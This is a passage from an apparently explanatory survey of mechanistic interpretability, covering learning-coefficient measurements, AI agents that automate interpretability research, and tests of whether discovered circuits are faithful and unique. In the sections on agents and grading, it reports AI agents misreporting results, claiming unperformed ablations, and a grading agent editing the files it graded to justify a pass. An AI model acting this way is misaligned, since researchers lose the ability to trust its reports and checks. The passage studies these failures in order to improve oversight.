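*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked the coefficient of whole models during training and used its changes to divide training into stages. Most of the stages coincided with clear changes in structure and behaviour. A two-layer language model with 3 million parameters first learned word pairs and then longer phrases. It next formed previous-token heads and then induction heads, before settling down in a final stage.

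The whole-model coefficient shows when a change happens but not where in the model. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) measures the coefficient for one head at a time by letting only that head's weights vary. The researchers did this for all 16 heads of the same two-layer model at many checkpoints, then clustered the resulting curves automatically. The clusters matched the types of head they had identified separately. Induction heads ended with low coefficients. Heads that memorise common phrases, which the paper calls multigrams, ended with higher ones, and the coefficient rose with the number of phrases memorised.

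Researchers can also vary the text on which they measure the loss. The two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on general text, but one had a much higher coefficient on computer code. Ablation confirmed that this head matters more for repeated punctuation and special characters. A similar comparison led to the multigram circuit that Hoogland described in an interview. The researchers measured the coefficients on text generated by a one-layer model, because such text contains only simple patterns. Starting at the stage when previous-token heads form, the coefficient fell in the first layer's multigram heads and rose in the second layer's heads. This suggested that the two layers had begun jointly predicting more complicated phrases.

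The theory behind these estimates assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues trust the ranking of the heads more than the estimated values.

### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility measures how a component would respond to a small change in the training data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define it for a component $C$ and a token $y$ in a context $x$ as

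$$\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\,L(w)-L(w^*),\;\; \ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\,\big]$$

where $L$ is the average loss, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on this token, and only the component's weights vary. If changes that damage the model overall also make this token especially hard to predict, the value is negative, and the component probably helps to predict the token. A positive value suggests that the component suppresses it.

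Baker and colleagues computed these values for many tokens in the two-layer model and put them in a table with a row for each token and a column for each head. They then applied principal component analysis to each layer. The first component explained at least 95% of the variation and was much the same for every head. It seemed to reflect where words begin and end. The second component separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others in each of four training runs. But it explained less than 2% of the variation, and the researchers already knew which heads to expect. In an unfamiliar model, it would be much harder to decide which of the small components to investigate.

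In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), Wang, Baker and colleagues followed the same measurements through training. Susceptibilities for repeated patterns began to rise slowly after about 2,000 steps, then rose rapidly shortly before step 10,000, as the induction circuit formed. The plots also showed a new group, the "spacing fin", in which spacing tokens such as spaces and line breaks separated from other tokens and were ordered by how many spacing tokens came before them. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to count spaces, but they haven't yet found the mechanism, which may involve many heads. The fin may also depend on the tokenizer, which produces an unusual number of separate spaces.

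In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) clustered 780,000 tokens in context by their susceptibilities in Pythia-14M. They found 510 interpretable clusters, including words that begin sentences, exponents in formulas, and commas in lists of email addresses. Half of the clusters matched features from sparse autoencoders, and the clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The agreement between such different methods is encouraging, although both could be picking up regularities in the text. Larger models also require more computation, because each component needs its own random walk.

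### A test on a billion-parameter model

Researchers have estimated these quantities in models with up to 9 billion parameters, but without an independently identified mechanism to check the estimates against. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) used ablation, patching and other standard methods to find such a mechanism in Pythia-1B, made up of 26 components that help the model close nested brackets. It then measured, at all 154 checkpoints, how sensitive the model's predictions were to small changes in the weights of each of its 144 heads and MLP layers.

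When a component's sensitivity changed between checkpoints, the effect of ablating it tended to change too, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. Most of this correlation came from a trend across the whole model, because replacing each component's ablation curve with the median curve for all components still gave 0.50. Sensitivity is therefore useful for finding when the model changes, but it is little help in choosing which component to examine.

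Another measure, closer to the local learning coefficient, counts the directions of change that the loss constrains. It was more specific to individual components, but it worked badly for the ones a search would look for. The correlation was 0.47 for components outside the circuit and 0.09 for those inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component gets stronger mainly along directions the loss already constrains, so the count hardly changes. A third measure had a correlation of 0.97, but it records the effect of slightly rescaling a component's output, which is almost a small ablation.

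The study also found that, under standard settings, the usual random walk moved each weight by several times the weight's typical size, so the model no longer made the same predictions. When the walk was restricted tightly enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the restriction. This makes earlier estimates for large models harder to interpret, though not necessarily useless. The wide-ranging walk still tracked how the model learned the distance back to the last unclosed bracket, which none of the local measures did.

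At the end of training, the estimated coefficients ranked the components in roughly the same order as ablation did, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified a circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

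## Giving the search to AI agents

Since 2023, researchers have used language models for jobs that automated searches leave to people, such as naming what a program found, devising a test and writing the prompts. At first the models did one job at a time. By 2026, AI agents were doing the whole sequence. An agent here is a language model that can run code, read the result and decide what to do next.

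| Step | What the agent does | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a label | Describes what activates a feature | The label misses the real trigger |
| Proposing a hypothesis | Suggests what a component contributes | The agent recalls a published answer |
| Designing prompts | Writes cases that should and shouldn't activate the part | The cases are too easy |
| Running an intervention | Writes and runs code for patching, ablation or steering | The code fails, or tests something else |
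| Judging the result | Decides whether the hypothesis survives | The agent explains away a bad result |

Agents can already run some fairly complex experiments from short instructions. In Goodfire's *you and your research agent*, for example, an agent found the difference between an image model's activations for smiling and frowning faces and added it to new images. Agents have more difficulty with steps that need judgement.

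### From one label to repeated tests

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published an early version of automated labelling in 2023. They showed a language model the texts that most activated a neuron and asked it to describe the neuron. This is one-shot labelling, because the model sees a fixed set of evidence once and runs no experiments of its own. Those texts show what a neuron responds to, but not which similar texts leave it inactive, so a one-shot label is often too broad. In related recent work, Goodfire used agents to write neuron descriptions.

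Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, add the missing tests. Their system has one agent that explains features, another that finds them, and a supervisor that passes requests to either. They tested it mainly on sparse autoencoder features from Google's Gemma 2 models. The explaining agent works in a loop:

1. Start with a one-shot label.
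2. Write 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the label is right, and 12 similar prompts that should not.
3. Run the prompts through the model and record the feature's activity.
4. Score the label on seven measures, such as whether a language model that reads only the label can pick out the activating texts.
5. Revise the label where it scored worst, and repeat.

If several different labels still do about equally well at the end, the agent reports that the feature is polysemantic.

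One of the seven measures is the effect size

$$d = \frac{\bar a^{+}-\bar a^{-}}{s}$$

where $\bar a^{+}$ and $\bar a^{-}$ are the feature's average activity on the two sets of prompts and $s$ is their pooled standard deviation. One feature had the one-shot label "expressions related to knowledge and understanding", particularly about technology and troubleshooting. Its effect size was 0, so the label predicted nothing. The loop found that the feature responds to informal French, and the best revised label had an effect size of 2.53.

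Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured the overall improvement by having the same language model write the one-shot label and up to four revisions, then checking which ranked first.

| Model writing the labels | Features | One-shot label ranked first | A revision ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

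The conclusion that revision consistently beats one-shot labelling rests on a lopsided comparison, because one original label competes with up to four revisions. If all five labels were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance. Gemini's revisions won at almost exactly that rate, and Claude's rate is too close to 80% to distinguish from chance with 60 features. GPT-4o mini's one-shot labels won nearly twice as often as the 20% expected by chance. Some loops may have stopped early, which would make the chance rate for revisions somewhat lower than 80%. A fairer test would compare the original with only the last revision, or with the best of four more one-shot labels.

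The scores are also noisy, because the agent writes a new set of prompts for each label. Two revised labels for the French feature have almost the same meaning, informal French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting, but one had an effect size of 2.24 and the other −0.72. The negative score means that the feature was more active on the prompts that were supposed to leave it silent than on those meant to activate it. The French example shows that the loop can fix a bad label, but the win rates don't measure how often it does.

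With GPT-4o mini, the loop took 13 model calls, about three minutes and $0.006 per feature, compared with $0.0002 for a one-shot label. Labelling a dictionary of 131,072 features with the loop would cost only about $800.

These labels mostly describe what activates a feature. Steering tests, which measure how changing a feature affects the output, were optional and did not normally affect the ranking. *From Input to Output* (2026) presents an agent that describes both the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effect on the output. It scores the two descriptions separately and saves successful revisions as skills to reuse on later features.

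### Finding the feature in the first place

The other loop in Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system starts from a request such as "find features selective for Spanish text". The agent assembles groups of prompts, records every feature's activity on them, and links each prompt to the 15 others with the most similar activity. A clustering program divides this network into clusters. A statistical test checks whether each feature is more active in one cluster than in the rest, correcting for the number of features tested. A language model screens the features that pass.

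The language model's screening removed most of the candidates that the statistics produced. It kept 6 of 3,394 for Hebrew and Arabic, and 30 of 753 for English, German and Dutch. The candidates it kept were clearly more active on the right kind of prompt than on random ones, although that is an easy comparison. The clustering was less dependable. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the true languages, it scored 0.315 with 20 languages and 500 prompts per language, but only about 0.03 with 17 languages and 200 prompts per language.

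*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark for this kind of search. It gave ten agents 20 concepts each, such as Portuguese or tax filing. For each concept, the agent had to pick the best of 131,072 features in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. It could write its own test texts and see which features they activated. The benchmark then used texts the agent had not written to compare its choice with a feature that people had selected.

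| Measure | Best agent | Human-selected feature |
|---|---|---|
| Prominence among all features | 75.4 | 100.0 |
| Separating the concept from similar texts | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steering the model towards the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Overall | 65.8 | 85.6 |

A different agent was best on each of the three measures, and Kimi K3 was best overall. For the steering score, a judge rated from 0 to 4 how strongly the model's answers expressed the concept. The best agent's features raised this rating by about 1.3 points more than the controls did, and the human-selected ones raised it by 2.3. The agents were good at finding features that correlate with a concept, but much worse at finding ones that make the model express it.

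Claude Opus 5 showed both good and bad judgement on the benchmark. When looking for a feature for cats, it found one that was very active on sentences about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", saw that the feature was active on those too, concluded that it was detecting the letters "cat", and rejected it. When looking for a feature for Portuguese, it sensibly wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English to test with, but then submitted a feature that was more active on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81).

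### Rediscovering known circuits

An obvious way to test an agent is to see whether it can reproduce a known finding. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* with six published circuits, including the one for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of each circuit and asked it what each component does. GPT-5 then compared the agent's answers with the published descriptions.

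The agent used an average of 14 tool calls per component and did fairly well, but no better overall than a one-shot system that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments. Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any tools. Claude listed the classes of attention head, what they do, and many of the layer and head numbers. GPT-5 also showed signs of having memorized the circuit.

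This contamination was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned during the experiments that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions did not use the published terms. It also made mistakes despite having seen the answers. For another task, tracking which object is in which box, it guessed an algorithm similar to the published one from the task alone, apparently without remembering the paper.

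To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results it received:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original result}+\alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

Accuracy hardly changed up to an $\alpha$ of about 0.7 and then fell sharply. An agent working purely from memory would do equally well at every $\alpha$, so the experiments did contribute. Accuracy may have held steady up to 0.7 because the agent filled the gaps from memory, or because the real pattern was still visible through the noise.

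The published answers aren't always right either. One head in Pythia-160M had been labelled a previous-token head, but the agent's results didn't fit that label. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Scoring the agent against published work would penalize it for noticing this.

They also tried grading without an answer key. If two heads have the same function, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They used this to score how well a proposed grouping puts similar heads together, from −1 to 1. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03, and random groups averaged −0.28. This score doesn't depend on human opinion, but an agent that recited the published groups would still do well.

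A safer approach is to use circuits that nobody has written about. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built a benchmark from 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, such as counting or sorting. They left out the two IOI models because agents might remember that circuit. For each component, their agent observes activity, proposes a role, and tests it with an intervention, up to three times.

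| Model running the agent | Correct role category | Correct description of the whole task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 62% |

There were only five role categories, and always choosing the most common one would have been right 44% of the time. The agents' written descriptions of single components were weaker, averaging at most 0.59 out of 1. Khan and colleagues found that the first hypotheses from the three stronger models nearly always fitted the observations, but the models had trouble testing those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests but often couldn't get them to run. Claude's code ran reliably but tested less of what Claude had proposed.

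They also tried a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, which was published after the reported training cutoffs of the models they used. Claude described 8 of its 10 components correctly and the other 2 partly. GPT-5.4 got 6 right. Gemini, which had described the artificial tasks best, got only 1, because it often mistook components whose activity merely reflected the answer for components that caused it. This is one circuit, but it is much better evidence of discovery than another IOI result.

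Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a statistical search rediscovered two of four neurons that people had manually identified as handling quotation marks in a small model of Python code. The search took under two minutes, compared with about a day of manual work. One of the two it missed responds to both single and double quotes, and the search looks for differences between categories. Because the search was statistical, it could not have relied on memorized neuron numbers. But the researchers chose the categories, which included single- and double-quoted strings, after the manual result was public.

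### New findings

Agents looking for a new mechanism can't simply recall a published answer, but their results can't be checked against one either. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious example. People give the system a topic, and four agents powered by Claude Opus 4.7 propose hypotheses, run experiments, verify the results and decide what to revise. The system can consult a database of 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms and 32 standard methods.

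One of its projects studied how models distinguish facts from people's beliefs. Suppose a model has stored the fact that the 2026 World Cup final is in New Jersey, and is given a prompt saying that James believes it is in Los Angeles. The model should answer "New Jersey" when asked where the final is, and "Los Angeles" when asked where James believes it is. Models often mix these up. The agents ranked the attention heads of Pythia-1B by their importance to each kind of question, then set the top heads to zero.

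Removing one head in layer 4 cut accuracy on what James believes from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the facts stayed at 71%. Removing a different group of heads cut accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on James's belief to 100%. Neither removal did much harm to the model's predictions of ordinary text.

Both groups of heads clearly matter to these questions, and their effects differ. It is less certain that they represent beliefs, because a head that copies any answer stated in the prompt would also help with James's belief, and heads that favour stored facts over the prompt would produce the other result. Replacing "James believes" with something like "an old poster gives the location as" would help separate the two explanations. People had already published work on how language models track characters' beliefs, so the finding is a set of new heads with a plausible interpretation.

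Wang, Fang and colleagues also had the system reproduce 16 papers, and it ran experiments more reliably than Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. Reproduction is a good test of whether an agent can carry out an experiment, but it can't show whether the agent interprets a new result correctly.

### Grading the agents' studies

If agents can produce studies this quickly, someone has to check them. In a talk, Chenhao Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, argued that the bottleneck had already moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents that run them. Tan's group built an agent called MechEvalAgent to do part of the reviewing. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, describe how it grades a study:

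- **Coherence.** Does the code follow the plan, and do the results support the conclusions?
- **Reproducibility.** Does the code run, and can a fresh agent that hasn't seen the report get the same results?
- **Generalisability.** Does the finding hold for another model or new data? The agent gets up to three attempts to find a suitable case.

The evaluation covered 30 studies. Agents wrote 20, half on known results and half on open questions, and people wrote the other 10. Over 90% failed at least one reproducibility check and 80% failed at least one coherence check. These rates are partly due to strict marking, because a study had to pass in all three runs of the grader, but some of the failures are serious by any standard.

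| Study | Reported | Found by MechEvalAgent |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, by an agent | Evidence that "strongly supports" the hypothesis | The circuit kept −4.2% of the behaviour |
| Acronyms, by an agent | A correlation of 0.66 | 0.72 on the full data, because the agent had used only 20 examples |
| Unanswerable questions, by an agent | An important circuit | Removing it had 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts |
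| Erasing concepts, by people | Results of several robustness tests | No code for those tests |

The IOI case is probably the most worrying, because the agent reported success even though the negative percentage means that the circuit favoured the wrong name on average. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was repeating what it remembered from published work. Tan gave similar examples in the talk. One agent's "validation" only checked whether the components it had named were on the list it had been given, and others reported ablations that did not appear in their code.

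Human experts graded the same studies and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported 51 more, mostly in reproducibility and generalisability, which take people a long time to check. The 20 it missed included a value reported as a neuron's importance across several tasks but calculated from only one. People needed 2.2 hours per study on average, while MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for a study written by another agent. A version that couldn't run code agreed with the experts only about 45% of the time, compared with over 80% for the full version.

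Those experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them graded each study, so the agreement figures are provisional. The grader also had some of the faults it was meant to detect. In early runs, it sometimes broke its instructions by editing the files it was grading so that it could justify a pass. Bai and colleagues restricted its file access, but it still occasionally changed code it was supposed to copy exactly. Tan conceded that nobody yet knows how to evaluate such a grader. The results support the view that reviewing is now the bottleneck, and automated review only partly relieves it.

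### More systematic, or only more plausible?

Khan and colleagues provide the best evidence that repeated experiments help. When they removed the testing step and kept the agent's first hypothesis, the share of tasks it described correctly fell with all four models, by between 1 and 14 percentage points. The rejected cat feature shows why testing helps, since one well-chosen counterexample ruled out an explanation that any number of sentences about cats would have supported.

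Tan, He and colleagues conclude, however, that informative counterexamples and accurate reading of the results matter more than the amount of searching. On SAEScientist-Bench, Claude Opus 5 tested an average of 80 features per concept and scored 65.4 overall, while Claude Sonnet 5 tested an average of 14 and scored 65.0. Kimi K3 tested an average of 32 and scored slightly higher than both.

An agent can also produce a good explanation without looking inside the model. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of their circuits to Claude Code with no prescribed procedure. It intervened on the model in only 15 cases, relied on observation in 12, and in the other 4 worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. It was less accurate than the structured agent about single components but described the tasks correctly as often, so the final task descriptions alone gave no reason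 to prefer either agent.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a stricter test, in which agents had to predict how editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents that only read the transcript, though the tools may well have given them more to say about the model.

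Agents make a search more systematic in coverage because they can apply the same test to thousands of features with little human effort. Whether the explanations are better depends on whether the tests could have proved them wrong, and agents are least reliable at designing such tests. Researchers can withhold some prompts from the agent, require an intervention before accepting any explanation, and log every failed attempt. The log is especially useful because it shows how many attempts the agent made, and an explanation that passed on the first attempt deserves more confidence than the best of forty.

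## Checking that a discovered mechanism is real

Every search produces a list of model parts and an explanation of what they do, and either can be wrong. The parts may matter only on the prompts used in the search, and even if the list is correct, the explanation may be mistaken.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small by three standards. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model, complete if it contains every part the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains no irrelevant parts.

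Write $F(C)$ for the circuit's score on the task and $F(M)$ for the model's. Faithfulness requires the two to be about equal. Completeness requires them to stay about equal when the same parts $K$ are missing from both:

$$F(C\setminus K)\approx F(M\setminus K)\quad\text{for every set } K \text{ of parts in } C$$

Minimality requires that each part of the circuit makes a difference, if necessary only after some other set of parts has gone.

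Suppose a model has three parts. Part A adds 4 to the score, B adds 4 only if A is missing, and D does nothing, so the whole model scores 4.

| Circuit | Score | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, B and D | 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

All four circuits are perfectly faithful, even B alone, which contributes nothing while the model is intact. The completeness test shows that A alone is incomplete. If a researcher removes A from both the circuit and the model, the circuit scores 0 but the model still scores 4, because B takes over.

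Testing faithfulness takes one comparison between the circuit and the full model, but a full test of completeness repeats that comparison with every possible subset of the circuit's heads removed from both. For the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, that would take 2²⁶ comparisons, or about 67 million, so researchers sample subsets or search for the ones that make the circuit and the model differ most.

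"Minimal" also has several meanings. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* illustrates four of them with a toy network that combines six parts by exclusive or (XOR). The parts carry $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1\oplus x_2$, $x_1\oplus x_2$ and 0. Two equal values cancel under XOR, so the network outputs $x_2$.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | A circuit that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one part is indispensable | All six parts |
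| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks the circuit | $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | $x_1$, $x_1\oplus x_2$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | $x_2$ |

The two copies of $x_1$ in the locally minimal circuit are unnecessary, but a search that tests removing one part at a time can't eliminate them. The paper proves that one pass of such a search reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. That condition can easily fail in GPT-2 small, which has heads that lower the score of the right answer.

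### False finds in a wide search

Suppose none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small is involved in some behaviour, and a researcher tests each one with a 5% false positive rate. About seven heads will pass by chance, since 144 × 0.05 = 7.2. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is $1-0.95^{144}$, or more than 99.9%. The same test on the model's 36,864 MLP neurons would produce about 1,800 false positives.

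The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. A head then needs a p-value below 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the head has no effect.) This keeps the chance of even one false find below 5%, but it also discards many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

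$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{144}\times 0.05$$

and keeps the first $k$ heads. On average, at most about 5% of the heads it keeps are false finds. If the four smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0006, 0.0009 and 0.02, and the rest are larger still, Bonferroni keeps one head and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps three.

Another remedy is to search on half of the prompts and retest the successful heads on the held-out half. Of the seven chance finds, only about 0.36 would pass again on average. But new prompts from the same template share its quirks, such as the fixed repeat length that lets a head pass the induction test without matching anything.

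Neither remedy shows that an effect is large enough to matter. With enough prompts, even a negligible effect becomes statistically significant, so a circuit should also be compared with random ones. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) built 100 circuits of a given size from random paths through the model. They required the candidate circuit to be more faithful than 90% of all such random circuits. To pass at a 5% error rate, it must be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100 sampled.

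On this test, the published IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. Two published circuits from very small transformers, one for induction and one for completing Python documentation (docstrings), were significantly more faithful than random circuits 30% as large as the model.

Shi and colleagues also set three much stricter tests:

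- **Equivalence.** The circuit should do better than the model on about half of the prompts, here between 40% and 60%, and worse on the rest.
- **Independence.** After the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score on each prompt should be unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection should matter more than removing a connection that the researchers had added at random. This test uses the Bonferroni correction.

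| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built into artificial models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The circuits are far from random, but about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, could be removed without making the circuit less faithful. The passes for equivalence and independence are weaker evidence than the failures, because a pass means only that the test detected no problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one.

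### A worked check on induction heads

Redwood Research's replication, which replaced a head's attention with an idealised rule, tested what the heads do as well as whether they matter. Its score was

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{rule}}}{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

If ablating the head raises the loss by 1 and replacing it with the rule raises the loss by only 0.35, the rule recovers 65% of the loss difference. The rule for the previous-token head recovered 99%, so it describes that head almost perfectly. The one-token rule for the induction head recovered about 65%, and including two-token matches added only 10 percentage points, leaving about a quarter of the loss difference unexplained.

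This test replaced only the attention. It did not check where the induction head gets the information for its queries and keys, which is an essential part of the standard account.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* covers those inputs as well. A hypothesis about a mechanism implies that some internal values can change without affecting the behaviour. For example, if an induction head's query depends only on the current token, anything else that feeds into the query could come from a different text. Causal scrubbing replaces values with ones from another text wherever the hypothesis permits, then measures how much of the behaviour remains.

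The researchers applied the method to a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer. Two of the model's heads were induction heads. They used texts ending in tokens after which induction often helps. The model's loss on these texts was 0.160, and rose to 0.213 when the induction heads ran on an unrelated text. The difference of 0.053 counts as 100%.

The researchers began with a simple account of the induction head, which makes three claims: its query comes only from the current token, its keys come only from the previous-token head, and the values it copies come only from the token it attends to. They tested each claim separately and then all three together, and revised the account four times.

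| Account | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of the first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves several first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Simplifies some of those heads again | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

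The simple account recovered only 35% of the difference, equivalent to a loss of about 0.194. It described the basic operation correctly but left out much of what the induction heads use. Most first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and change its representation in a predictable way. The induction heads rely on that change, and also on the two tokens before the current one. Some of the researchers who first described induction heads had predicted the 35% figure roughly correctly, so they evidently knew that the account was simplified.

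The 35% is consistent with the 65% from the replacement test, because that test supplied the attention pattern directly, while scrubbing made the head compute its own pattern from partly unrelated inputs.

A higher score is not always better, because an account that permits no replacements would score 100% and explain nothing. The version that scored 91% let several heads behave normally. The last version scored 86% but was more specific, treating some of those heads as attending only to the current token when they contribute to the queries. Since the researchers used the scores to guide their revisions, testing the final account on another model would be more convincing than the 86% score.

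### How the method changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed the choices involved in computing a faithfulness score and found that seven earlier studies had each combined them differently. Researchers choose whether to replace whole heads or single connections, whether to replace them with averages or with values from a contrasting prompt, and whether to do this at every token position or only at those outside the circuit.

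The original study of the IOI circuit reported that the circuit kept 87% of the behaviour. Miller and colleagues got scores above 100% and below 0% with other combinations of measurement choices. Replacing single connections at specific positions, which matches the published description of the circuit most closely, gave a median well above 100%. The score was also higher when "John" came before "Mary" in the opening clause than when "Mary" came first.

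A circuit's score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. If we average first, both average 2.25 and the circuit scores 100%. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%. In the IOI data, some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while matching it on few individual prompts, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases too.

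Some of these differences arise because each method is a reasonable test of a different task. Setting the heads' outputs to zero also removes the information that a name should come next, while replacing them with their average over similar prompts preserves it.

The same distinction explains why ACDC had recovered the exact circuit in two artificial transformers only when it replaced values with zeros. In one of them, a connection carries only token positions. These are the same in every prompt, so substituting a value from a contrasting prompt changes nothing and makes the connection look useless, while substituting a zero removes the information and makes the connection look essential. The reference circuits were based on zeros. When Miller and colleagues instead compared the results with the connections needed under contrasting values, ACDC and two other methods recovered both circuits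 perfectly.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Two circuits with no parts in common can pass the same test. In the XOR example above, $x_2$ alone reproduces the network exactly, and so does the pair $x_1$ and $x_1\oplus x_2$.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the different explanations that fit networks small enough to search completely. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two inputs, then tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they counted the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activity. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

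They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for places where the network might implement them. Swapping internal values gave exactly the predicted outputs for both algorithms at 159 different sets of locations. This is a problem for methods such as distributed alignment search, which treat successful swaps as evidence that the network uses the proposed algorithm.

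As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced this number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

The counts somewhat overstate the disagreement. The search did not require circuits to be minimal, so it counted circuits separately even if they differed by only one superfluous neuron. If a network contains two working copies of a mechanism, finding both is correct, and a completeness test would show that neither is the full explanation. The many interpretations of a single circuit are harder to dismiss, because they give conflicting accounts of what the same neurons compute.

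Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses to finding more than one explanation for a model's behaviour. One is to accept that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts the behaviour and lets people control it, even if others exist. Another is to set a stricter standard, for example by requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network and justify each omission. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, since several can be equally small and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an otherwise different explanation. Combining several kinds of evidence may narrow the choice.

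These networks are also tiny compared with language models, which have to reuse the same parts for many tasks. The result for several logic gates suggests that this reuse could reduce the number of explanations, but nobody has shown that it leaves only one. A successful test therefore supports a circuit only against the alternatives that the researchers tried, and they should list those alternatives in the paper.

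### When a head's role does not transfer

The same caution applies to a single head. Researchers often say that a head "selects the operation" or "detects the subject" because removing it damages the behaviour and its output contains the relevant information. A stress test from June 2026 asked whether such evidence supports a stronger claim. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested attention heads in three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. The study had four steps:

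1. **Necessity.** Remove the head and check that this task suffers more than the others.
2. **Decodability.** Check whether a simple classifier can read the task from the head's output.
3. **Repair.** Remove the head, then put its original output back at the positions of the prompt and measure how much of the damage disappears.
4. **Transfer.** Copy the head's output from a prompt that asks for one operation into a prompt that asks for another, and check whether the model switches operations.

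The last step needs controls, because copying internal values can change an answer for reasons unrelated to the proposed mechanism. One control used output copied from a prompt asking for the same operation as the target, and another used output from a prompt with the same answer but a different operation.

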